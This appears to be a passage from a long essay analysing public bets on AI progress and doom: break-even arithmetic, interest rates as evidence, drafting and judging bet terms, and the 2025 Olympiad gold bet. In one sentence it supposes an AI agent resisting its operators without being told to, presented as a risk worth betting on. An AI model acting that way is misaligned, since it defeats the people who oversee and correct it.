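Over the 13 years of the 2017 bet, a dollar at 5% interest grows to $1.89, so the break-even probability is 1 − 0.5 × 1.89, or about 6%. In the 2026 bet the money doubles in less than four years, while a dollar earning interest would grow only to about $1.20, so the break-even probability is about 40%. On these assumptions, Yudkowsky could have taken his bet while thinking doom by 2030 very unlikely, but Colbourn needed to think it a serious possibility.

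The answer depends heavily on the interest rate, particularly over 13 years.

| Real interest rate | Break-even for the 2017 bet | Break-even for the 2024 and 2026 bets |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
| 10% | Below zero | 29% |
| 15% | Below zero | 16% |

When the break-even point is below zero, the pessimist should take the money even if he is certain the world will survive. For the 2017 bet, this happens when the real interest rate is above about 5.5%, which is why Caplan called it mainly a bet that real rates would stay below that level.

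The right rate for a particular pessimist is what he would otherwise pay to borrow, or what he could earn on money he keeps. Colbourn had no stable income and couldn't get a bank loan. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but that rate wasn't guaranteed. He told Grilo's readers that he expected his start-up and crypto investments to more than double by the deadline if the world survived. If he was right, the bet would pay off for him even with no chance of doom. He also thought a euro given to PauseAI now was worth far more than two euros given in 2028.

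Colbourn's decision to bet therefore doesn't show that he had a 40% credence in doom. His stated estimate is better evidence. He put the chance that doom would spare him the repayment at about 50%, though Grilo noted that Colbourn's median date for extinction fell slightly after the deadline. Colbourn bet mainly to show that he was serious. He had hoped to bet against an accelerationist who thought his fears were nonsense, but found a fellow effective altruist instead.

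### Whether the loser will pay

If the pessimist has a chance *d* of defaulting when the world survives, the expected repayment falls to *K*(1 − *d*), and the break-even probability becomes 1 − (*R*/*K*)(1 + *r*)^*t*/(1 − *d*). For Colbourn's bets at 5% interest, a 10% chance of default lowers the break-even probability from 40% to 33%, and a 40% chance lowers it to zero.

Grilo made the same calculation for his side of the bet. His investments would have grown by about 20% over the period, so to break even he needed to get back at least 60% of the €20,000 on average, and he assumed he would get 90%. He estimated the chance of extinction before the deadline at less than one in two million, so nearly all his risk was that Colbourn wouldn't pay, which has little to do with AI.

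Collateral would protect the optimist, but it can remove the pessimist's reason to bet. Suppose a pessimist has €20,000 and locks it up as security for a €10,000 advance. If he expects to die before the deadline, he would do better to spend the €20,000. Colbourn answered that he thought survival about as likely as not, so he planned to keep roughly half his wealth for the long term anyway. A house would be better collateral, since he could live in it while it secured the bet, but he had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce such a contract.

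A commenter pointed out that a pessimist who sincerely expects doom may not repay. Someone who is nearly sure the world will end in four years has little reason to protect his reputation after that, and may think it right to spend the repayment on preventing doom instead. Colbourn replied that he would pay even if he thought doom 90% likely, because people grabbing short-term gains at everyone's expense had caused the danger. An optimist who bets with him is relying on his character.

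### Why pessimists don't borrow more

Caplan says that anyone who took AI pessimism seriously would obviously borrow massively to enjoy the final years, and that he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be doing so. His argument has some force because any loan works as a prepaid bet. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish give the example of someone who thinks humanity has a 50% chance of dying out within a year and can borrow at zero interest. If she borrows $10, her expected repayment is $5. She should keep borrowing at any interest rate below 100%.

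Few people can borrow on such terms, and lenders want evidence of income or assets. Those who can borrow may not need Caplan. Commenting on the Grilo bet, Zach Stein-Perlman estimated that Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000 elsewhere and repaid about €15,000 after four years, rather than €20,000. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him, which is a good reason in his case, but a pessimist with a well-paid job couldn't give it.

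Most pessimists also spread the risk of extinction over decades. Suppose a woman gives extinction a 3% chance every year, so that she thinks it more likely than not within 25 years. If she took a five-year loan at 8% above inflation, she would owe $1.47 for every dollar borrowed. She has an 86% chance of living to repay it, so she expects to pay $1.26. Unless she is in a hurry to spend, she should borrow only at real rates below about 3%. A low-rate mortgage might qualify. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Zvi Mowshowitz advises readers against debt but makes an exception for mortgages.

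Mowshowitz, a writer who thinks AI is very likely to end in catastrophe unless people solve extremely hard problems first, adds that a borrower who means to repay in 2033 has to start preparing now, and so gains little to spend. He also thinks living and spending as if there were no tomorrow can be fun for a day or perhaps a month, but not for years. A person also needs far less certainty to warn others about a risk than to stake their finances on its date.

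These replies don't help people who claim near-certainty about the near future. *You can't really bet on doom*, a LessWrong post, retells the psychologist Paul Bloom's story of a computer science professor who told a festival audience that AI had about a 99% chance of wiping out humanity within ten years or so. Bloom asked whether he was saving for retirement or for his children's education, and he avoided the question. By his own estimate, he should expect to repay only about two cents per dollar borrowed on a ten-year loan at 8%, so Caplan's challenge still applies to him.

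Even so, his ordinary finances would not prove that he was bluffing. The same post cites research showing that people who know they will die soon change their spending surprisingly little, apart from medical bills, and nobody concludes that they doubt their doctors. The post argues that a pessimist who spends his pension on a bunker and a farewell tour will lose the trust of the officials he hopes to persuade.

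Some people do change their plans. *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes colleagues who have stopped saving, and one commenter regretted ever having paid into a pension. Forgoing a pension is weak evidence, though, because plenty of people who have never thought about AI also don't save.

### Interest rates as a test of belief

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish apply the borrowing argument to everyone. People would save less if they expected to die soon. They would also save less if they expected to be very rich soon, because they could spend more today and still be better off later. In either case, less money would be available to lend, so real interest rates would rise. The paper defines transformative AI as AI that either makes the world economy grow by more than 30%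 a year or kills everyone.

They rely on the Ramsey rule, a standard equation for the real interest rate: *r* = *ρ* + *σg*. *ρ* is how heavily people discount the future, which includes their chance of dying. *g* is the growth they expect, and *σ* is how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

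In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues put a well-known set of forecasts into a fuller version of the model, with a yearly chance of transformative AI that starts at 2% and rises to 4%. The model gave a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% with no prospect of such AI. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. They concluded that investors put very little weight on transformative AI arriving within ten years, and that anyone who disagreed could borrow at low rates or bet on rates rising.

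A bet on interest rates is almost entirely a test of beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive. In the paper's model, the predicted rate rises only from 5.8% to 6.3% when the probability that transformative AI kills everyone goes from 0% to 100%. An accelerationist and an AI risk advocate who agree about timing should therefore expect almost the same interest rate.

Real rates have risen since. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded that March, Halperin put the 30-year rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He thought the fight against inflation had probably caused the rise. He also thought the test can provide evidence against 30% growth arriving soon, but could not easily detect a boom with 5% growth.

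Critics doubt that well-informed investors would move interest rates even if they saw extinction coming. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* imagines a machine that pays out $100 the day after transformative AI arrives, when its owner will be dead or too rich to care. Nobody would want to hold the machine on the last day, so nobody should pay for it the day before, or at any earlier time. A bet on rising rates has the same flaw unless ordinary savers become worried early enough for the investor to enjoy the profit. Since tens of millions of people would have to save less before rates moved much, the post compares interest rates to a poll of the upper middle class. The argument seems right about sudden extinction but is less convincing about a boom with warning signs. One commenter knew many investors who were already betting on AI through shares and also liked cheap 30-year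 mortgages.

Economists also disagree about which way rates would move. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, argues that if future goods are much better than today's, a dollar saved will buy more happiness later, so people may save more. Caleb Maresca has published models with opposite results. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete to build up wealth because the rich will control more of the AI labour, and rates rise substantially. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes his later model, in which growth jumps from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to almost zero.

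The most direct evidence goes against the simple prediction. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) tracked American government bond yields before and after 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

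Under the simplest model, this would mean that impressive new AI systems made investors expect slower growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance. There are other explanations. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than government spending, which makes government debt safer and lowers its yield. Andrews and Farboodi say their data can't show which explanation is right. Investors do seem to respond to AI news, but as long as economists can't agree whether good news about AI raises or lowers yields, a low interest rate is weak evidence that AGI is far away.

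### What surviving to 2030 would show

Caplan will win both his bets if people are alive on 1 January 2030. How much that should count against the pessimists depends on how likely they thought doom was by that date. Suppose an optimist treats survival as certain and a pessimist gives doom a 6% chance. The Bayes factor for survival is then 1/0.94, or 1.06, and an onlooker who was undecided between the two should end up only 52% confident in the optimist's view. If the pessimist had said 40%, the factor would be 1.67 and the onlooker should reach about 63%. If the pessimist had said 90%, the factor would be 10 and the onlooker should reach 91%.

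Yudkowsky would lose very little by this measure. According to Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky would be very surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2050 but has little confidence about when it will come before then. Colbourn has more to lose, since he thought extinction about as likely as not by early 2028. But his forecast combined two claims, that AGI would come within five years and that it would be 90% likely to kill everyone. If 2030 arrives without AGI, he will have been wrong about the timing but can still hold the second claim.

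An older bet comes closer to testing the danger alone. A reader of Caplan's 2017 announcement wrote that he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and that Yudkowsky would owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone created a superintelligent AI that was "nonaligned" and the world was not destroyed. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky expects to gain if he puts the chance of that below 1%. He can't lose just because superintelligence arrives late or never. But if one arrives and leaves everyone alive, Yudkowsky could say that it must have been aligned, and the two would have to agree on what "aligned" meant.

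## Writing terms that both sides will accept

Two people who want to bet on AI have to agree on the claim in dispute, what will measure it, how far the measure must move, the deadline, who decides, and what happens if the answer is unclear. The claim usually starts out too vague to bet on. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, suspected that AI would change the world economy dramatically, but couldn't say whether for better or worse. Bryan Caplan expected AI to take decades to matter much, as electricity did. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan dismisses that summary as "vague poetry" and gives the terms they settled on.

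Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to the end of 2044, the world's real output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Fourfold growth over 20 years means about 7.2% a year, and Karnofsky believes he would have lost the same bet over every earlier 20-year period in history. At these odds, he should expect to gain if he thinks the combined chance of the two outcomes is above about 17%.

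The terms fit Karnofsky's beliefs, but they don't separate how fast AI will advance from how dangerous it will be. An accelerationist who expects a boom and an AI risk advocate who expects a collapse would both want Karnofsky's side. Even a boom might not please the accelerationist, because Caplan has agreed to count goods that misaligned AI systems make for their own purposes.

### Ten tasks in place of a definition

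"AGI" is at least as vague a term as "dramatic change". *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* replaced it with ten tasks in December 2024. If AI systems can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Gary Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Miles Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. They left out physical work, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet wouldn't depend on robots.

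| Task | Human standard | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film and explain its plot, characters and jokes | Ordinary adult | No formal test |
| 2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult | No formal test |
| 3. Write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts | Ordinary adult | No formal test |
| 4. Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | No formal test |
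| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | Frequent failures in practice, no formal test |
| 6. Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Expert | Length achieved, reliability not shown |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction | The very best | Not done |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | The very best | Not done |
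| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | The very best | Arguably done in mathematics |
| 10. Turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | The very best | No formal test to the agreed standard |

Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so he must be about 91% confident of winning to break even. He may need less confidence than that, because both men have pledged to give the money away whoever wins, and the winner only chooses where it goes. If Brundage would have given $20,000 to charity anyway, and thinks Marcus's choice would do half as much good per dollar as his own, he needs only 82%. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. The stakes are weak evidence of Marcus's confidence, because he could accept them if he put Brundage's chance of winning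 anywhere below 91%.

The bet is about how fast AI will progress, and the two men disagree less about its dangers. Brundage expects very rapid progress but wants "brakes" on it. Marcus worries about rapid progress unless researchers also get much better at aligning AI with human values.

In September 2026 Marcus wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved still looked to be "approximately zero". No task has an official result yet, because the judges won't rule until after the deadline. The evidence is much better for some tasks than for others.

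AI looks weakest at books and screenplays. Zvi Mowshowitz's verdict in *AI #190*, in October 2026, was "Writing still needs work", and no AI-written book or film seems to have come close to the reputation that tasks 7 and 8 require. Prizes may not be a reliable test, though. Five months earlier, in *AI #169*, Mowshowitz had dismissed a Commonwealth literary prize as "slop", the usual word for bad AI-generated text. If AI prose did get past that jury, a panel would have to decide whether this was evidence of good writing or only of poor judging.

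Code is the opposite case. The same newsletter reports that AI rewrote Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, in another language in nine days. The new version was over a million lines long, and the bet requires only 10,000. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) reports that by July AI systems were completing week-long programming tasks. But someone rewriting a program can copy the behaviour of the old one, which is a far more exact guide than a non-expert's description. Few human teams, moreover, meet the "bug-free" standard over 10,000 lines.

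On legal briefs, Marcus's *Promises are cheap* cites a database of cases in which courts caught lawyers relying on material that AI had made up. It grew from 112 cases in early 2025 to 914 by February 2026. These cases involve careless lawyers using whatever tool they had, and the database omits sound briefs. A system that looked up each citation before filing might well pass.

Task 9 is the hardest to judge. Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward, in September 2026, and hundreds of other open problems by October. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and a proof can answer a great question without changing how anyone works. Marcus could reasonably argue that such a result isn't "paradigm-shifting", as could Brundage that few scientists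 ever do anything as hard.

The discovery must also come "with little or no human involvement", which is hard to check afterwards. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians ran First Proof, a test of ten problems whose solutions they had not published. Scientific American's *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet* found it too soon to tell how many of the ten AI had solved without human help. Anyone could enter with any system, and Nature later noted that nobody could independently check whether people had helped.

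Marcus and Brundage have already had to revise two of the tasks. They specified that the obituaries must match those in the New York Times, a standard most adults could not meet. After the mathematician Daniel Litt objected to the wording on proofs, they changed the test to require success on 20 out of 20 papers, using only proofs that build on mathematics already in computer-checked libraries or no more than a few pages beyond it. The published terms still list the number of extra pages as "TBA".

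So "approximately zero" is a fair count of the tasks that AI has publicly completed on the bet's terms. But the bettors agreed on a more generous standard, under which a task counts if it is technically feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried it. If AI can do the first six tasks and the proofs, that makes seven, and the eighth would have to be a great book, a great screenplay or a great discovery. The bet could then depend on how three or five judges interpret "Nobel-caliber".

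Bettors can avoid that kind of argument by using numbers. In another bet on AI timelines, reproduced in Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, one condition was a score above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator. Another was a robot that could unload a dishwasher at a speed "comparable" to a person's, which the bettors defined as less than 120% of the average human time. A score is easy to check, but it covers much less than the word "general" does.

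A partial solution is to name something for comparison. *Hurtling through 2026*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a forecast that AI will make a ten-hour text adventure game as good as the human-made *Counterfeit Monkey* from a one-paragraph prompt. The forecaster judges the result by their own taste, but readers can play *Counterfeit Monkey* to see what standard the AI's game has to meet.

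Listing the tasks also limits what the loser can say afterwards. In February 2026, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on individual tasks is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence. Marcus had earlier agreed with Brundage that completing eight of these ten tasks would be strong evidence of it. These positions are compatible because strong evidence can still be insufficient, but if Brundage wins, readers will be able to hold Marcus to his agreement that the evidence is strong.

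### Seventeen ways to lose

Freddie deBoer rejected terms like AGI because he thought they let people move the goalposts endlessly, whereas economic figures are more or less objective (quoted in Kling, *AI and the Economy*). He therefore offered Scott Alexander a $5,000 bet that the American economy would still be "normal" on 14 February 2029. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists his 17 conditions, all of which must hold for him to win.

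| Area | deBoer's conditions |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Unemployment is at most 18%. At least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 are in the labour force. No occupational category has lost half its jobs. |
| Growth | Real GDP is between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level. Productivity growth has not passed 8% in any year or 20% over the three years. |
| Prices and markets | The S&P 500 share index is between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level. Inflation has averaged between −2% and 18% a year. |
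| Companies | The median profit margin in the Fortune 500 is between 2% and 35%. The five largest companies make up at most 65% of the S&P 500's value. |
| White-collar work | Employment in professional and business services is down by at most 35%. Combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers is down by at most 45%. Real median pay in computing is down by at most 60%. Graduates still earn at least 30% more than people who stopped at high school. |
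| Inequality | The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1, is below 0.60. The top 1% receive under 35% of income. The top 0.1% own under 30% of wealth. Median household income has not fallen by more than 40% relative to the mean. |

The thresholds look far too generous to deBoer, as many readers said. A commenter under Kling's post, apparently deBoer himself, answered that unemployment had reached 15% only a few years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI, and that it was hard to choose limits that another such disaster wouldn't break. That is a real difficulty, since none of his conditions mentions AI. But with limits this loose, AI could wipe out a third of professional and business jobs by 2029 and deBoer would still win, so his win would be only weak evidence that AI does little. He could have used much tighter limits with a clause cancelling the bet after a pandemic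 or a major war.

The bet can be risky even if each condition is very likely to hold. If the conditions are independent and each has a 97% chance of holding, the chance that all 17 hold is 0.97¹⁷, or about 60%. Traders on Manifold, a website for betting with play money, had also put deBoer's chances at about 60%, and Kling's estimate was about the same.

But the conditions are not independent, because a shock that destroyed office jobs would also raise unemployment and shake the stock market. DeBoer's chance lies somewhere between 49%, if no two conditions ever failed together (1 − 17 × 0.03), and 97%, if all 17 always held or failed together. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an upheaval in which each condition has an even chance of failing, and that otherwise each has about a 1 in 190 chance of failing. Each condition still holds 97% of the time, but the chance that all of them hold rises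 to about 87%. Simply multiplying the 17 probabilities would therefore make deBoer's chance look much too low.

A single badly worded clause could also produce a price of 60%, and may well have done so here. The clause on occupations doesn't define "category". The Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts jobs into a couple of dozen major groups and tracks about 800 detailed occupations. One trader assumed that deBoer meant the major groups. Another replied that the bureau's manual uses the word for the detailed occupations, and pointed to interpreters and translators as one already in trouble.

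If the clause refers to major groups, deBoer is very safe, since the bureau expects none of them to change by more than 12.4% in the decade to 2034. If it refers to individual occupations, there would be a 55% chance of at least one of the 800 losing half its jobs, even if each had only an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of doing so. Kling noticed the same problem and thought the clause rash. Adding the words "major group" would have fixed it.

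### Why the date changes the bet

Alexander didn't accept the 2029 date. Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* quotes his reply that his median date for AGI was the early 2030s and that effects this large might take a few more years. He was willing to make "the same bet for 2036".

Keeping the same thresholds but moving the date from 2029 to 2036 would make it much easier for deBoer to lose. The economy would have to grow by more than 10.5% a year to break his upper limit on GDP by 2029, but by only 3.1% a year to break it by 2036, which a long ordinary boom might deliver. The annual rate needed to break the limit on total productivity growth would fall from 6.3% to 1.8%, roughly the normal American rate, so deBoer could lose even if AI had no effect. The two would have had to renegotiate most of the numbers along with the date.

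Alexander wanted more time because he separates what AI can do from what employers use it for. In *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The "diffusion gap" is his term for the time from then until AI actually does half of those jobs. Companies first have to adopt the systems, train them for particular uses and get past regulators. He gives a 25% chance that the gap will be shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it will be shorter than ten.

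AI could do half of all knowledge work by February 2029 only if AGI arrived by then and spread in much less than three years. If those two events are independent, the chance of both is at most about 7% by Alexander's figures. This isn't exactly his chance of winning, because some of deBoer's conditions could fail well before AI did half of all knowledge work. But it explains how Alexander could expect AGI soon and still turn down a bet on the economy of 2029.

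Capability and economic effect therefore need separate bets. Todd found that by October 2026, AI had exceeded most forecasts of its abilities, especially in mathematics, but had not greatly changed GDP or employment. A bet on fast progress in mathematics would have won by then, while a bet on mass unemployment by that date would have lost. Both sides would have claimed to win a single bet on whether AI is "a big deal."

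The two sides need a third bet about whether AI is dangerous. In his offer, deBoer called Alexander an "AI enthusiast", but Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems too powerful for people to stop will want to eliminate humanity. If unemployment passed 18% in 2029, deBoer would owe $5,000, but people would have learned little about what such systems would want.

### Who decides, and what happens in doubtful cases

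Caplan judges his own bet with Karnofsky, but the wording favours Karnofsky, who wins if Caplan finds it merely "plausible" that output crossed one of the thresholds. Caplan also has to estimate true output, not just use the official figure. If AI systems were building huge amounts in outer space and statisticians left it out, he would count it, which no published statistic could do. He also has a reason to judge fairly, since his reputation as a bettor is probably worth more to him than $5,000. People do sometimes rule against themselves, as Litt did when he conceded his own bet on AI mathematics in August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

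The weakness of a personal judge is that only the bettors have to trust him. An AI risk advocate who thinks Caplan doesn't understand the subject has no reason to accept his ruling. Caplan may also be unable to give one. If either bettor dies or becomes incapacitated, nobody pays, but one of three named substitutes, starting with the economist Alex Tabarrok, still declares a winner. This clause hurts Karnofsky in one of the two cases where he wins, because a catastrophe that halved the world's output might easily kill one of the bettors and cancel his winnings.

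Marcus and Brundage chose to have a panel judge their bet, and they have to agree on its members. The judges can consult anyone they like and take months to decide. A panel suits the tasks, since no statistical agency measures whether a screenplay is good enough for an Oscar. But the terms don't name the judges or provide for the case where the two men can't agree on them. It would be better to choose the judges early, because by late 2027 it may be clear which one or two tasks will decide the bet, and each side will then be able to guess how any candidate would vote.

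Official statistics are the hardest to accuse of bias, which is why deBoer used them, as did Moll and MacAskill. But statisticians design their categories for other purposes and revise their figures, so bettors need to specify the table, release and definition. Moll and MacAskill even specified that only humans count as population.

The two sides can also use a public market to settle a bet, but the result will only be as clear as the market's rules. The creator of Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* found Marcus's own rulings on his 2024 predictions "somewhat debatable" and promised to go by "general consensus" instead. He admitted this was not well defined and said he wouldn't bet on the market himself. The Polymarket question about Tesla's robotaxis that Tangermann described had clearer rules, which specified what would count as a launch.

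Prediction markets may be more useful before a bet is made than after. Soon after deBoer published his conditions, play-money traders found the flaw in the clause on occupations. One of them had to read the clause on computing wages three times to work out which direction it meant. If deBoer had posted a draft and waited a week, strangers would have pointed out these problems for free.

Some results will be unclear no matter who judges them. One of Caplan's readers joked that output might stop at 3.99 times its 2024 level. Moll and MacAskill planned for a near miss by agreeing to wait for a later estimate. Caplan and Karnofsky rely on the word "plausible", which gives Karnofsky the benefit of the doubt. Marcus and Brundage's rule about feasibility gives Brundage a similar advantage. DeBoer's offer had no such rule, though any of its 17 conditions could have produced an unclear result.

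### Arguing about the past without terms

When two sides haven't agreed on terms in advance, they tend to argue about what each of them meant. On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long been sceptical of AI doom, to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He called formal debates a spectator sport and asked whether bets shouldn't be about verifiable predictions rather than persuading an audience. They also disagreed about what Pinker had already said. Alexander accused Pinker of calling people like Alexander paranoid, and Pinker replied that he had called scenarios preposterous but had never called Alexander names.

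In his written reply, Alexander presented Pinker's earlier remarks as a series of failed predictions. He wrote that with each new version of OpenAI's GPT language models, Pinker seemed to think it implausible that AI would get any more intelligent. In 2022 Marcus had shown that GPT-3 couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table if there are two and someone adds another. Alexander predicted that later versions would manage it, and by his account Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do it easily. In 2023 Pinker pointed to similar blunders and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

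The remark about the trophies comes closest to a proper forecast, because it has a task and a natural time to check it, and Alexander was right. The remark from 2023 has no measure, threshold or date. AI could improve a great deal without improving exponentially. The length of the tasks it can complete has grown exponentially, as Alexander points out elsewhere, while its effect on GDP has barely shown up. Pinker never said which measure he meant, and he was wrong about task length but right about GDP.

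Anyone who scores old claims has to make this sort of choice for the person who made them. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu looks at a November 2024 talk in which Zitron, a critic of the AI industry, called Meta "kind of a dying company". Luu checks this against Meta's accounts, which show that revenue rose from $135 billion in 2023 to $201 billion in 2025, and operating profit from $47 billion to $83 billion. That is a sensible way to tell whether a company is dying, and Zitron's claim does badly by it. But he could still answer that he meant the quality of Meta's products, because he had not agreed to any terms that ruled this out.

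Pinker's defence is similar but better. He says he was arguing about the nature of intelligence, and that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can know only what observation and experiment reveal. That isn't a forecast about GPT-4, so GPT-4's abilities couldn't disprove it. But according to IT Home, a Chinese technology site that reported on his letter, he also concedes that he underestimated how capable language models would become.

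In November, Pinker (2026) applied the same method to Alexander. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, he quotes *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario co-written by Alexander in which AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. He notes that the scenario's most likely year, 2027, was then six weeks away, but adds that the forecasters' median dates were later.

The most likely year for an event can still be an unlikely one. Alexander says he gave events only about a 20% chance of moving as fast as the scenario. If so, he thought the scenario was probably too fast, and a quiet 2027 would hardly count against him. It would count more heavily against a co-author who had given it a 60% chance. A jointly written scenario doesn't show which bets each author would have taken.

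They have even less to go on when they argue about extinction. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance at one in five on one occasion and one in three on another, without saying by when. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) quotes Pinker's description of such numbers as "moods with decimal points". That criticism is only partly fair, because Alexander has published a rough timetable in which people lose the ability to stop AI around 2040. But nobody would survive extinction to check the forecast, and a single outcome can't show whether 20% was the right probability.

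Most of the statements that Pinker and Alexander dispute concern the speed of AI progress, on which Pinker has already made concessions. He objects that the doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, and no improvement from one GPT to the next would answer that objection. Robbins observes that both men consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it but not ban it. Pinker takes seriously the risks of bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper restraints. If the two ever draw up a bet, the last of these risks would be the best subject, because an agent that resisted its operators without being told to would surprise Pinker more than Alexander.

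## What happened when bets on AI progress came due

Pinker and Alexander never agreed on terms for a bet, but people in five other cases did, and their bets about AI progress have since come due or nearly come due. Each loser has had to decide how many of their other views to give up.

### A medal at the Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, debated takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano expected a fairly gradual takeoff that would show up in the economy first, while Yudkowsky thought it could be abrupt. Both count as AI risk advocates because they took the risk of catastrophe seriously.

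Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought were more likely in Christiano's view of the future than in his own, such as the world economy doubling within a four-year period before the world ends. But he could win that bet only once the end was too near for four more years of growth, and Christiano thought that was an unsatisfying time to pay out.

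Christiano and Yudkowsky settled for a disagreement about school mathematics. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets teenagers six hard problems over two days. In February 2022 Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave AI an 8% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard, within the normal time limits, at any of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%. They staked what Christiano called epistemic credit rather than money.

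In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced that experimental models had each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Math Olympiad, just enough for gold. OpenAI said its model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, according to a statement quoted in the programmer Simon Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. Readers argued at first about whether this met the standard, but Christiano confirmed that it did.

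Yudkowsky had put the chance of an AI winning gold at 16% and Christiano had put it at 8%, so the win favours Yudkowsky's forecast by a Bayes factor of 0.16 / 0.08 = 2. Someone who had trusted the two forecasts equally should now favour Yudkowsky's by 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. If no AI had won gold, the factor would have been 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour, and the same person would have given his forecast a probability of 52%. Christiano had worked this out beforehand in bits, where each bit doubles the odds. Yudkowsky would gain one bit if an AI won gold, and Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit if none did.

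That factor compares two probabilities that each came from a few hours' thought, and both are only loosely connected to a theory of takeoff. Suppose an abrupt takeoff made an early gold 13% likely and a gradual one made it 11% likely. The Bayes factor between the theories would be only 1.18, and an undecided onlooker's confidence in an abrupt takeoff should rise from 50% to 54%. One reader of Christiano's post thought 1.05 was more accurate, which would raise it to only 51%. The medal is even weaker evidence about doom, since people who disagree about danger could have given gold the same chance.

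Christiano wrote down how much the result would change his own views. A gold would perhaps raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a "hard", or abrupt, takeoff from 30% to 50%. In odds, those are increases by factors of 2 and 2.3. He reasoned that an early gold would mean that progress depends more on how hard engineers work on a particular problem and less on gradually scaling up models. To be consistent, he also had to lower both estimates slightly if no gold came, to about 24% and 28%. He listed what the bet would not address, including deep facts about intelligence and whether progress is smooth in fields where many people are already competing.

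He had also said he would change his view less if AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened in 2025. His 8% estimate had already allowed for luck, since at least one of the four contests might well have mostly problems that suited AI. He was more confident that AI would not solve the hardest problem, giving it only a 4% chance.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that luck played a large part in the medal. The five problems that the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. Someone who knew the systems of early 2025 therefore had good reason not to be impressed by the result. But this doesn't justify Christiano's forecast, because he made it more than three years earlier, when no system was near that level.

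By the time the result came in, a reader who had followed the whole exchange wrote that they had lost track of the underlying views the two men disagreed about.

### Seven milestones

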